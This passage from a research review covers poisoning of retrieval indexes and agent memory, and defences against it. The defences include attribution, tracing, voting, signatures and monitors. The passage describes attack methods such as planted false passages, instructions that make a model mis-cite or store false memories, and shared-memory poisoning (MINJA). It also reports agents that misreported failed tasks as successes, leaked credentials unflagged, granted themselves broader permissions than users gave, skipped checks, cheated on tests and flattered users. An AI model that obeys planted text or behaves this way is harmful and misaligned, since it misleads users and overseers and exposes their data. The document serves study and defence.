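| Neither | −3 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |

An auditor would find both passages in either case, but would miss both by removing one copy at a time. The equal weights don't show whether deleting one passage is enough, so the auditor still has to test the combinations.

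### Context or training?

Abbas and colleagues tested how well attribution scores separate passages that a model used from passages it merely cited. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen used passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. ContextCite reached 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, and removing one passage at a time gave 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. These results do not support the earlier expectation of Cohen-Wang and colleagues that ContextCite would not attribute an answer to any passage if the model answered from what it had learned in training.

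*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found the same with two other models. ContextCite was the best method tested at predicting the effect of removing random parts of the context, but no method did better than chance at telling whether a part had supplied the knowledge. Both results can hold because a passage can make a model more confident of something it already knew, and removing it then lowers the probability of the answer. Abbas and colleagues add that removal weakens the support for every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between two. Changing 90 to 75 in the passages, as in their replacement test, forces that choice.

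### Tracing planted passages

After an attack, an investigator may have to search a much longer context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones and splits them in half, then repeats the scoring and splitting until single passages remain. The researchers planted five false passages per question in the index, then compared this method with others on contexts of 50 retrieved passages. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of a method's chosen passages that were planted.

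| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| ContextCite, with 500 subsets | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Give the model each passage alone | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly at identifying the planted texts, because the other four still produced the false answer. Giving the model each passage alone did nearly as well as TracLLM in about an eightieth of the time, because each planted text was enough to produce the answer. Testing passages alone would miss a rule split between two of them. Asking the model for citations is also fast, but an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it cite something else.

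Cleaning the index requires looking beyond the five passages in the model's context, because lower-ranked copies move up when those are deleted. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, designed RAGOrigin for this. It starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported, ranks the whole index by similarity to the question and gives the model five passages at a time, in order. It stops once half of these batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each tested passage on its similarity to the question and on how well a small language model can predict first the question and then the wrong answer from it. A clustering program splits the passages into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the operator deletes the high-scoring group.

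In the main tests, with nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin missed under 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean ones. After the flagged passages were deleted, the attacks succeeded on no more than 1% of questions. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

An earlier system, RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses a language model to judge which retrieved passages are poisoned and repeats the search until it finds no more. It worked well against planted false answers. Against four attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer, it missed enough poisoned passages that the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time, because instructions in the planted texts also misled the judging model.

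RAGOrigin assumes that poison caused the wrong answer. Its clustering always produces a high-scoring group, so it could flag harmless passages if the mistake came from the model's weights. An operator should therefore remove the flagged passages from a copy of the index and ask the question again before deleting anything. Deleting a whole passage may also remove correct text, which is why *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces poison to the exact characters within a passage.

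### Letting passages vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that limits in advance how much a bad passage can affect the answer. In its simplest version, the model answers a multiple-choice question separately from each passage and the most frequent answer wins, so each passage controls only one vote.

Suppose the winning answer leads by *L* votes. Corrupting a passage can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. After *n* corrupted passages, the lead is still at least *L* − 2*n*, so the result cannot change if

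*L* > 2*n*.

For ten passages that vote 8 to 2 for a refund period of 30 days, the lead is six:

| Corrupted passages | Worst possible vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 |
| 1 | 7 to 3 |
| 2 | 6 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 5 |

The guarantee covers two corrupted passages, whatever they contain. It can cover more if an attacker can only add passages, because each added passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If the last three passages included both votes for 90 days, three additions would still leave the majority answer ahead, 7 to 3.

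This guarantees only that the result stays the same. If eight of the ten passages were copies of the outdated page, the vote would return the wrong answer, and one new page with the correct policy couldn't change it. Voting also fails when the answer requires combining two passages, since neither produces it alone. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "30 days" and "one month". One version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps the frequent ones and has the model write a final answer from those alone. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, using voting for multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. The last column is a lower bound that holds for any single planted passage.

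| Task | Ordinary retrieval | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG reduced accuracy slightly on short questions and by almost ten points on biographies. Its guarantee is much weaker for free text than for multiple choice, although it often did better in practice than guaranteed. It cut the success rates of attacks on short answers and biographies from up to 100% to 15% or less. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. Each test used only 50 or 100 questions.

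### A guarantee about embeddings

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating a separate answer for each passage. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It then picks the group whose embedding lies closest to more than half of the others, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's three embeddings. If one of the eight passages is bad, 35 of the 56 groups don't contain it, which is a majority. If two are bad, only 20 groups contain neither, which is not. The stated poisoning rate in the experiments is 20%, or 1.6 of eight passages, which falls between these cases.

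The guarantee limits how far poison can move the group's embedding, but it does not directly limit changes to the answer. For Mistral-7B under the *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions, the average limit was about 70 degrees (1.23 radians) out of a possible 180, and in another setting it was 134 degrees. Such limits are too loose to rule out a change of meaning, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from its test results.

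With Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on 1% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset when PRA-RAG was used, compared with 9% for RobustRAG and 46% without a defence. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds to answer and RobustRAG took 27, but PRA-RAG was less accurate under attack, at 62% compared with 66%. The difference was larger on HotpotQA, where questions need several facts, with PRA-RAG at 37% and RobustRAG at 56%. Without an attack, ordinary retrieval scored 55% on HotpotQA. The paper gives both 49% and 38% for PRA-RAG, so the defence lowered accuracy by between 6 and 17 points.

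### What a signature proves

An operator can also control which documents enter the index. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes this for government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. Each document arrives with a record of its source, the time and a hash of its text, signed by the publisher with a secret key. The index rejects documents with a missing or forged signature. The search then multiplies each similarity score by a trust value, such as 0.8 for an agency's publication and 0.3 for a public comment.

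In the shop example, the forum post's score would fall from 0.44 to 0.13, while the official policy's would fall only from 0.41 to 0.33, so the policy would rank above the post. The outdated help page is also official, so it would score 0.35 and still rank above the current policy.

Patil tested the design on 500 passages with 63 planted documents and 200 questions. The table shows attack success rates:

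| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

Signatures made no difference against insiders. The content checks flag a new document if it seems to contradict authoritative ones, lacks support from others or differs greatly from the usual text on its subject. These checks depend on a clean starting index, and the attack success rate rose to 12.9% when 10% of the index was already poisoned. They also skip documents already in the index, and when an insider changed a single number in 20 existing documents, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. Comparing each document with a stored hash would reveal such an edit.

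This is a small test of a prototype. Patil simulated the signatures and wrote simplified versions of the competing defences. Patil also argues that if a share *p* of the documents carries signatures, attacks can succeed at most 1 − *p* times as often as before. That doesn't follow if the index still accepts unsigned documents, because an attacker needs only a few passages that rank highly, however many signed documents the index contains.

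A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved this exact text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true or still in force. The content checks can't prove this either, because the first page to announce a real change from 90 to 30 days would contradict the existing pages and have no support from others, much as an insider's forgery would. The outdated help page would keep its valid signature until the shop withdrew it or an expiry date in the record passed.

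## How does an agent change as its memory fills up with ordinary work?

Most of an agent's memory is notes that the agent wrote itself and nobody reviewed, unlike the documents in a retrieval index, which a publisher can sign. These notes accumulate even if no one attacks the agent, and any later task may draw on them. They often help, but they can also make the agent repeat old mistakes or include one customer's details in a reply to another.

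### What agents gain from memory

Memory lets an agent reuse what worked before without retraining the model. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that could look up records of their earlier attempts with agents that had no memory, using simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Averaged over three open models, the agents with memory completed 53.5% of new tasks, compared with 40.6% for those without, and they did better in all nine combinations of model and task type.

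Failures are worth recording too. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) found that an agent built on GPT-5.5 used more of the required tools and gave more correct final answers when it had notes on past successes, past failures or both.

On software tasks, the benefit of memory can be hard to tell from chance. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), agents with memory solved an average of 17.3 to 20.4 tasks that agents without it failed, and failed 15.3 to 21.4 that agents without it solved. But when two runs without memory were compared, each also solved an average of 18.1 tasks that the other failed. Of the 383 cases in which an agent made good use of a memory entry, 260 were on tasks it solved every time without memory. To show that memory helps, a developer therefore also has to repeat the runs without memory.

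### Repeating past cases, errors included

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that look up similar past cases and use them as examples. One answers clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on network devices. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved case, the more closely the agent's output resembled that case's stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right but does harm otherwise.

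Each agent began with 100 or 180 records. The researchers then varied which new cases it saved, and measured the share of tasks it got right:

| New cases saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

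The agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, though the difference was clear for only two of the three. The last row represents a strict human reviewer, which few deployed agents have. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 followed past cases in the same way.

A small calculation shows how an agent can get worse by itself. Suppose the shop's assistant looks up the most similar past refund. It decides correctly 90% of the time if that earlier decision was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Let *s* be the share of right decisions in its memory. If the assistant saves every new decision, *s* drifts towards the point where new decisions are right as often as stored ones:

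*s* = 0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67.

An assistant that starts with only correct cases therefore begins at 90% accuracy and declines towards 67%, even though the customers and the model stay the same. If a reviewer keeps every wrong decision out of the agent's memory, accuracy stays at 90%.

Condensing cases into rules adds another risk, because a wrong rule influences the next attempts, and the agent may then derive the same rule again from the records of those attempts. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents that stored only rules and summaries averaged 49.0%, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only records and 59.9% for agents that worked out fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it.

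Coding agents also follow old solutions that do not fit the current task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory. Across five memory systems, its reviewers found 115 failed attempts in which a stored solution had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit.

### When a method that worked stops working

A note that is correct when the agent saves it can become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without notice. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field became "guests". The agent's tool description listed the new name, but the agent still used the old one. The calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored the event without participants. The agent then told the user that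 it had scheduled the event.

Outdated experience did the most harm when the documentation was incomplete, for example when it gave priorities from 1 to 4 without stating whether 1 or 4 was the highest. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, agents with current experience in 100% and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

More practice made agents check less. In another series, with the earlier tasks still in the conversation, success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, but by only 20 to 30 points when it was in a memory file, a set of retrieved notes or a saved script. Telling the agent to read back the stored result before reporting success raised the success rate from 46% to 91%, but took more than twice as many model calls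 as a task with current experience.

Facts about users also go out of date. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested a memory that did not resolve updates and found that 70.3% of prompts contained a personal fact that a newer one had replaced.

### Why counting violations over time misleads

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary work makes an agent less safe. They had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. They counted violations, such as replies that leaked private information or made promises the assistant wasn't authorized to make.

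The running total of violations rose steeply for the assistant with memory, but it also rose for the one without. As Enron approached collapse, messages became more frequent and more sensitive, which would have given any assistant more chances to go wrong. The assistant with memory committed more violations, but it is unclear from the totals whether the amount of memory made the difference.

The remedy is to keep the questions the same and change only the memory. The researchers reset the agent, replayed the first 200 messages and froze the resulting memory. They then asked 40 test questions in read-only mode, so that the questions and answers did not enter the memory. They repeated this after 400 messages, 600 and so on. The same model also answered each question without memory.

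They blamed memory for a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Let *U*(*x*, ℓ) be 1 if all of this holds for question *x* after ℓ messages, and 0 otherwise. The rate is then

*q*(ℓ) = (1/40) Σ *U*(*x*, ℓ),

where the sum runs over the 40 questions. This applies the counterfactual test to the whole memory at once, so it does not identify the entry at fault. It also counts only harm, because a reply that memory made safer does not lower the rate.

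### What the frozen memories showed

The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and two synthetic collections of about 4,000 emails each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the synthetic emails, designs that search the whole history by meaning reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 as their memories grew. Short-term memory, which keeps only the latest messages, mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. The Enron rates were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but showed the same trend.

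Some violations each came from one old memory entry. In one case, the assistant used an outdated postal code from memory although the current conversation contained the correction. Other violations came from combining entries. Two emails listed severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and the memory program summarised these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

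Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one, to test whether their order mattered. Rates for most designs still rose as memory grew, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than its order. The exception was MemTree, which arranges notes in a tree and had much lower rates after the full shuffle.

They also link higher rates to summaries, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the rate also rose steeply with their plain long-term memory, which retrieves only original text. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect was smallest in a system that stores abstract notes and larger in systems that store detailed records. Both papers associate wide-ranging retrieval with greater risk, so the evidence better supports limiting what the search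 can reach than avoiding summaries.

### The same test on agents with tools

The second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that run on a user's computer with access to files, the command line and passwords. Both store agent memory in plain text files. In each of 20 developer tasks, the agent had earlier saved a note on how to do a job, such as checking that a service is running. Following the note could expose a credential. Each credential was a unique string, so a program could detect every leak without a judge.

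Before each task, the researchers filled the memory with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 in seven combinations of model and platform, and leaks became more common in all seven as memory grew. The rise was steepest for Haiku and smallest for Opus. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 0.10 (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (six of 20) on SecLaw. These counts are too small to show that the platforms differ. No agent pointed out the unsafe behaviour.

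The risky note was the same at every memory size, so the unrelated notes must have made the agents more likely to follow it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a longer memory weakens the effect of safety instructions, and that routine notes about configurations make credentials seem ordinary. The added notes both lengthened the memory and filled it with more routine configuration details, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

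### How far to trust the rates

The researchers chose some of the test questions because at least one memory design had failed on them in a trial run, so the rates of 0.3 to 0.5 do not show how often a deployed assistant would fail. On randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but showed the same upward trend.

The automated judge is a bigger problem, because about half of its reports of violations were wrong. People checked 855 of its comparisons and found 81 violations caused by memory. The judge reported all 81, but also 80 that people rejected. On the registrar's emails, 71% of its reports were wrong. If the checked sample is typical, a reported rate of 0.4 corresponds to a true rate of about 0.2. The judge agreed with people on about 91% of the comparisons, but so would a judge that never reported a violation, because violations were rare.

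Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every memory size and so cannot create a trend. But in their own check, the judge wrongly flagged 17% of safe replies written with memory and only 5% of those written without it. If its false alarms depend on whether there is a memory, they may also depend on how large the memory is. The experiment on OpenClaw and SecLaw is better evidence for the trend because it needed no judge.

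### A monitor that checks retrieved notes

If memory can cause a violation only by returning unsuitable material, a program can check for such material before the model replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the question with those in each retrieved note, and also uses the notes' ages and similarity scores. When the monitor predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory or send the case for verification.

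The monitor's recall, the share of violations it caught, was 0.970 on the medical emails and 0.984 on the registrar's. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, follows from the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so *P* = F1 · *R* / (2*R* − F1).

The reported F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573 give a precision of roughly 0.54 and 0.40, so about half of the alarms were false. (The result is approximate because the scores are averages over eight memory designs.)

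Even these figures are probably too favourable, because they treat the judge's decisions as correct. If the monitor is equally likely to flag the judge's correct and mistaken reports of violations, only about a third of its alarms on the medical emails and an eighth of those on the registrar's emails point to real violations. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the system answer without memory, but it would be a poor use of staff time if a person had to review each one.

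### One-off requests that become standing rules

An agent can save a harmful note after a reasonable request. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent saved a note. In a new session, the agent received a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing payment details, where a check would have revealed a problem.

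Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of runs. When they had their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Of 599 notes, 93% gave the agent broader permission than the user had given, much like the shop's refund rule drawn from one lost parcel.

Careless note-writing is only part of the cause. The two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs when given the original conversation instead of the note. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, and the system always loaded the note, whereas a search might not have returned it.

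Notes on sound working methods can also mislead agents. Some agents first repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right solution. They then took a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the stronger Fable 5's rate only from 18% to 19%.

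### Do stored user details make assistants more agreeable?

Many assistants store facts about their users to give more relevant answers. This could also increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without a summary of what the conversations revealed about the user, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. With the summary, this rate rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. But Llama became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation that had nothing to do with the user, so part of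 the effect can come from having any earlier conversation in the context.

For questions with an agreed answer, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then counted how often a model that had answered a related question correctly by itself switched to the user's answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial memory systems:

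| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The full conversation did much less harm than the notes, apparently because the memory systems kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or objected (42.1%), but it was 6.9% if the user had accepted the objection.

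Stored beliefs can also improve answers. When the user's belief was correct, notes from the three systems corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science and medicine. Memory therefore moves a model towards the user's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

What users have said earlier can make a model too lenient or too critical. In tests by Liang and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of the errors in users' mathematics once they had asked for kindness after a painful event, up from 22.0%. When users had complained that lenient feedback harmed them, Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

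The effect of personal details also depends on the assistant's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) measured emotional support separately from acceptance of the user's views. Personal details always increased emotional support, but their effect on independence varied. Models became more independent of the user's views when giving personal advice, less independent in debates, and neither in moral judgements. Jain and colleagues' measure does not separate support from acceptance, so some of the agreement they found may have been emotional support.

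There is less evidence on how this affects what users learn or feel. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) used language models to simulate learners, and these acquired less accurate knowledge from a personalised model than from an ordinary one.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile from a survey, and the third's had no personal information. Personalisation affected people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. But changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have attributed those changes to memory, just as the Enron totals would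 have been misleading without an assistant that had no memory for comparison.

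## How do false entries and instructions get into an agent's memory?

An agent takes notes as it works, but it also reads web pages, emails, files and tool results that other people wrote. Someone without access to the memory can therefore plant a false entry by putting a sentence where the agent will read it and relying on the agent to save it.

Soon after assistants began to remember earlier conversations, security researchers showed that attackers could plant false entries and instructions in their memory. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a blog post, described false memories planted in OpenAI's chatbot through connected apps, uploaded documents and browsing. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrated the same kind of attack on an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. The technique is called indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions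 hidden in content that it should only read. These demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it works.

### Four write channels

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels by what starts a write and what decides its content. Suppose the shop's assistant looks up a late parcel on a courier's website, where someone has added the false claim that the shop gives refunds for 90 days. The claim could enter the assistant's memory through any of the four:

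| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | How the false rule gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself | The page tells the assistant to remember the rule |
| Standing policy | New information arrives, and the developer has told the agent to save whatever is useful | The model's judgement of what is useful | The page states the rule as a fact, and the model thinks it worth saving |
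| Compaction | The context is full or the session ends | The model's summary | The summary keeps the rule because it seemed important |
| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a task it may have to repeat | The model's judgement of which steps belong to the task | The assistant saves "take the refund period from the courier's page" as a step |

Of the four channels, only the explicit instruction contains a command that a filter could look for. In the other three, the model selects what to store, so an ordinary-looking sentence can be enough to create a false entry.

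Dash and colleagues trace the problem to several weaknesses. A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell which parts came from the user. Developers' instructions for saving and summarising are usually vague and don't ask the model to separate trusted sources from others. Most agents also store entries without further checks. Saved procedures carry an extra risk in agents that revise them after each use, because these agents treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. A planted step can therefore become more firmly established over time.

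### From the courier's page to a refund

Suppose the assistant saves the 90-day rule in a memory that it uses for all customers. Three weeks later, another customer asks for a refund on day 60. The search fetches the note, and the assistant pays. This request is unrelated to the late parcel, and the courier's page is no longer in the context. Unless the note records its source, nothing connects the refund to the page.

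Three things had to happen. Let *w* be the share of attempts in which the agent writes the entry to memory, *r* the share of written entries that a later task retrieves, and *u* the share of retrieved entries on which the agent acts. The share of attempts that end in the planted action is then

*w* · *r* · *u*.

If *w* is 0.90, *r* is 0.50 and *u* is 0.60, their product is 0.27. A report on this attack could correctly give its success rate as 90%, 60% or 27%, depending on what it counts as success. As with retrieved passages, the counterfactual effect excludes the share *b* of cases in which the agent would have done the same anyway, so it is *w* · *r* · (*u* − *b*).

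Published figures mix these rates. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for how often the agent wrote the entry, and "retrieval success rate" for how often it later acted on a written entry, which combines *r* and *u*. Most other work uses "attack success" for the final action. Among newer benchmarks, *MemSecBench* (2026) follows 310 cases through writing, use and forgetting, and *MemForm* (2026) has a clean and a poisoned version of each of its 1,016 cases. *MemoryDojo* (2026) runs tasks one after another, so an entry from one session can affect several later ones.

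### One model in two agents

Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases and ran them on two agent platforms, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After each attempt, the researchers inspected the memory, then started a new session with a request on a related subject.

| What the outside text contained | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on, of those written | Hermes: written | Hermes: acted on, of those written |
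|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task with a harmful step, saved as a procedure | not supported | not supported | 58.3% | 61.7% |

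Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The paper's summary figures, 50.46% written and 41.05% acted on, are averages across the two agents and don't describe either one.

Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its memory once it exceeds 2,200 characters, and loads the memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves an entry only if it decides to search for one. Some of OpenClaw's low rates may therefore reflect entries it never looked up, which the combined measure cannot show.

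In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the test was simpler than real use because the agent didn't have to fetch the planted text. The text arrived next to the user's request, in a block labelled as outside data.

### Related and unrelated requests

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three rates separately. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code. The document makes the assistant store a false statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the entry has no effect until the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation.

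They tried to plant 500 entries meant to influence conversation and 200 meant to influence an agent's actions. To test the later stages, they used a common set of 400 entries for every model, so that a model which had stored few of them still received a full test. Half the later requests concerned the subject of the entry and half did not. These are the results for actions, with the model writing its own memory and a separate program choosing what to retrieve:

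| Model | Written | Related request: retrieved | Related request: acted on, if retrieved | Unrelated request: retrieved | Unrelated request: acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
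| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

The subject of the later request made the largest difference. From start to finish, the attack produced the planted action in 3.0% to 66.0% of related requests, depending on the model, but in at most 5.0% of unrelated ones. For entries about conversation, the ranges were 41.0% to 73.9% for related requests and 0.0% to 1.0% for unrelated ones. The refund request on day 60 would count as related because it is what the planted note is about, even though it has no connection to the late parcel. A question about a kettle's warranty would probably not retrieve the note.

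Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the entries, but it acted on 60% of them once they were in its context. Its protection came almost entirely from not storing them, which would not help against an entry that got into memory another way. The share of entries stored also depends on which program writes to memory. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 91.5% to 46.5% when a separate memory manager decided what to save.

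Multiplying the separate rates gives only a rough estimate of the end-to-end rate. For GPT-5.4 the product is 79%, well above the highest end-to-end rate of any model. This may be because the entries a model readily stores differ from those it readily acts on.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the entry in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the experiment, so these figures confirm that the problem exists in real products but are weak evidence of how often a new attack would work.

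### When other users write to a shared memory

If an agent shares one memory among all its users, an ordinary user can poison it by asking questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called MINJA. In one test, the attacker's questions to a medical-records agent included the false claim that one patient's data was now stored under another patient's number. The agent answered as if this were true and saved its answers as examples for later. Someone who then asked about the first patient could receive the second patient's data.

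Dong and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o that handled medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. They used 10 or 15 attack questions for each target. On average, 98.2% of these questions led the agent to produce the false reasoning that the attacker wanted stored in memory, and 76.8% of later questions about the target led to the same false reasoning. The 76.8% is a share of all later questions about the target, so multiplying it by 98.2% would be a mistake. They did not report how often the search returned the planted records.

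The memories in these tests held few genuine records about the targets. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical-records agent whose memory already contained six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The table gives the share of attacks in which the agent used the wrong patient's data.

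| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries, twice as many attack questions | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six legitimate entries, twice as many attack questions | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate entries mostly kept the planted ones from being retrieved. When the agent retrieved more entries, some planted ones were among them. It is less clear what protected Llama, because Sunil and colleagues use "injection success rate" to mean retrieval in one passage and storage in another.

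The experiment was small, with a single pair of patients, and its memory search compared questions by the number of characters that differ, whereas most current systems compare meaning. The results of Dong and colleagues suggest that how well legitimate entries protect an agent depends on what those entries are about. When they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it hardly changed in online shopping. They point out that questions in the first database are short and similar, so genuine records can easily outrank planted ones.

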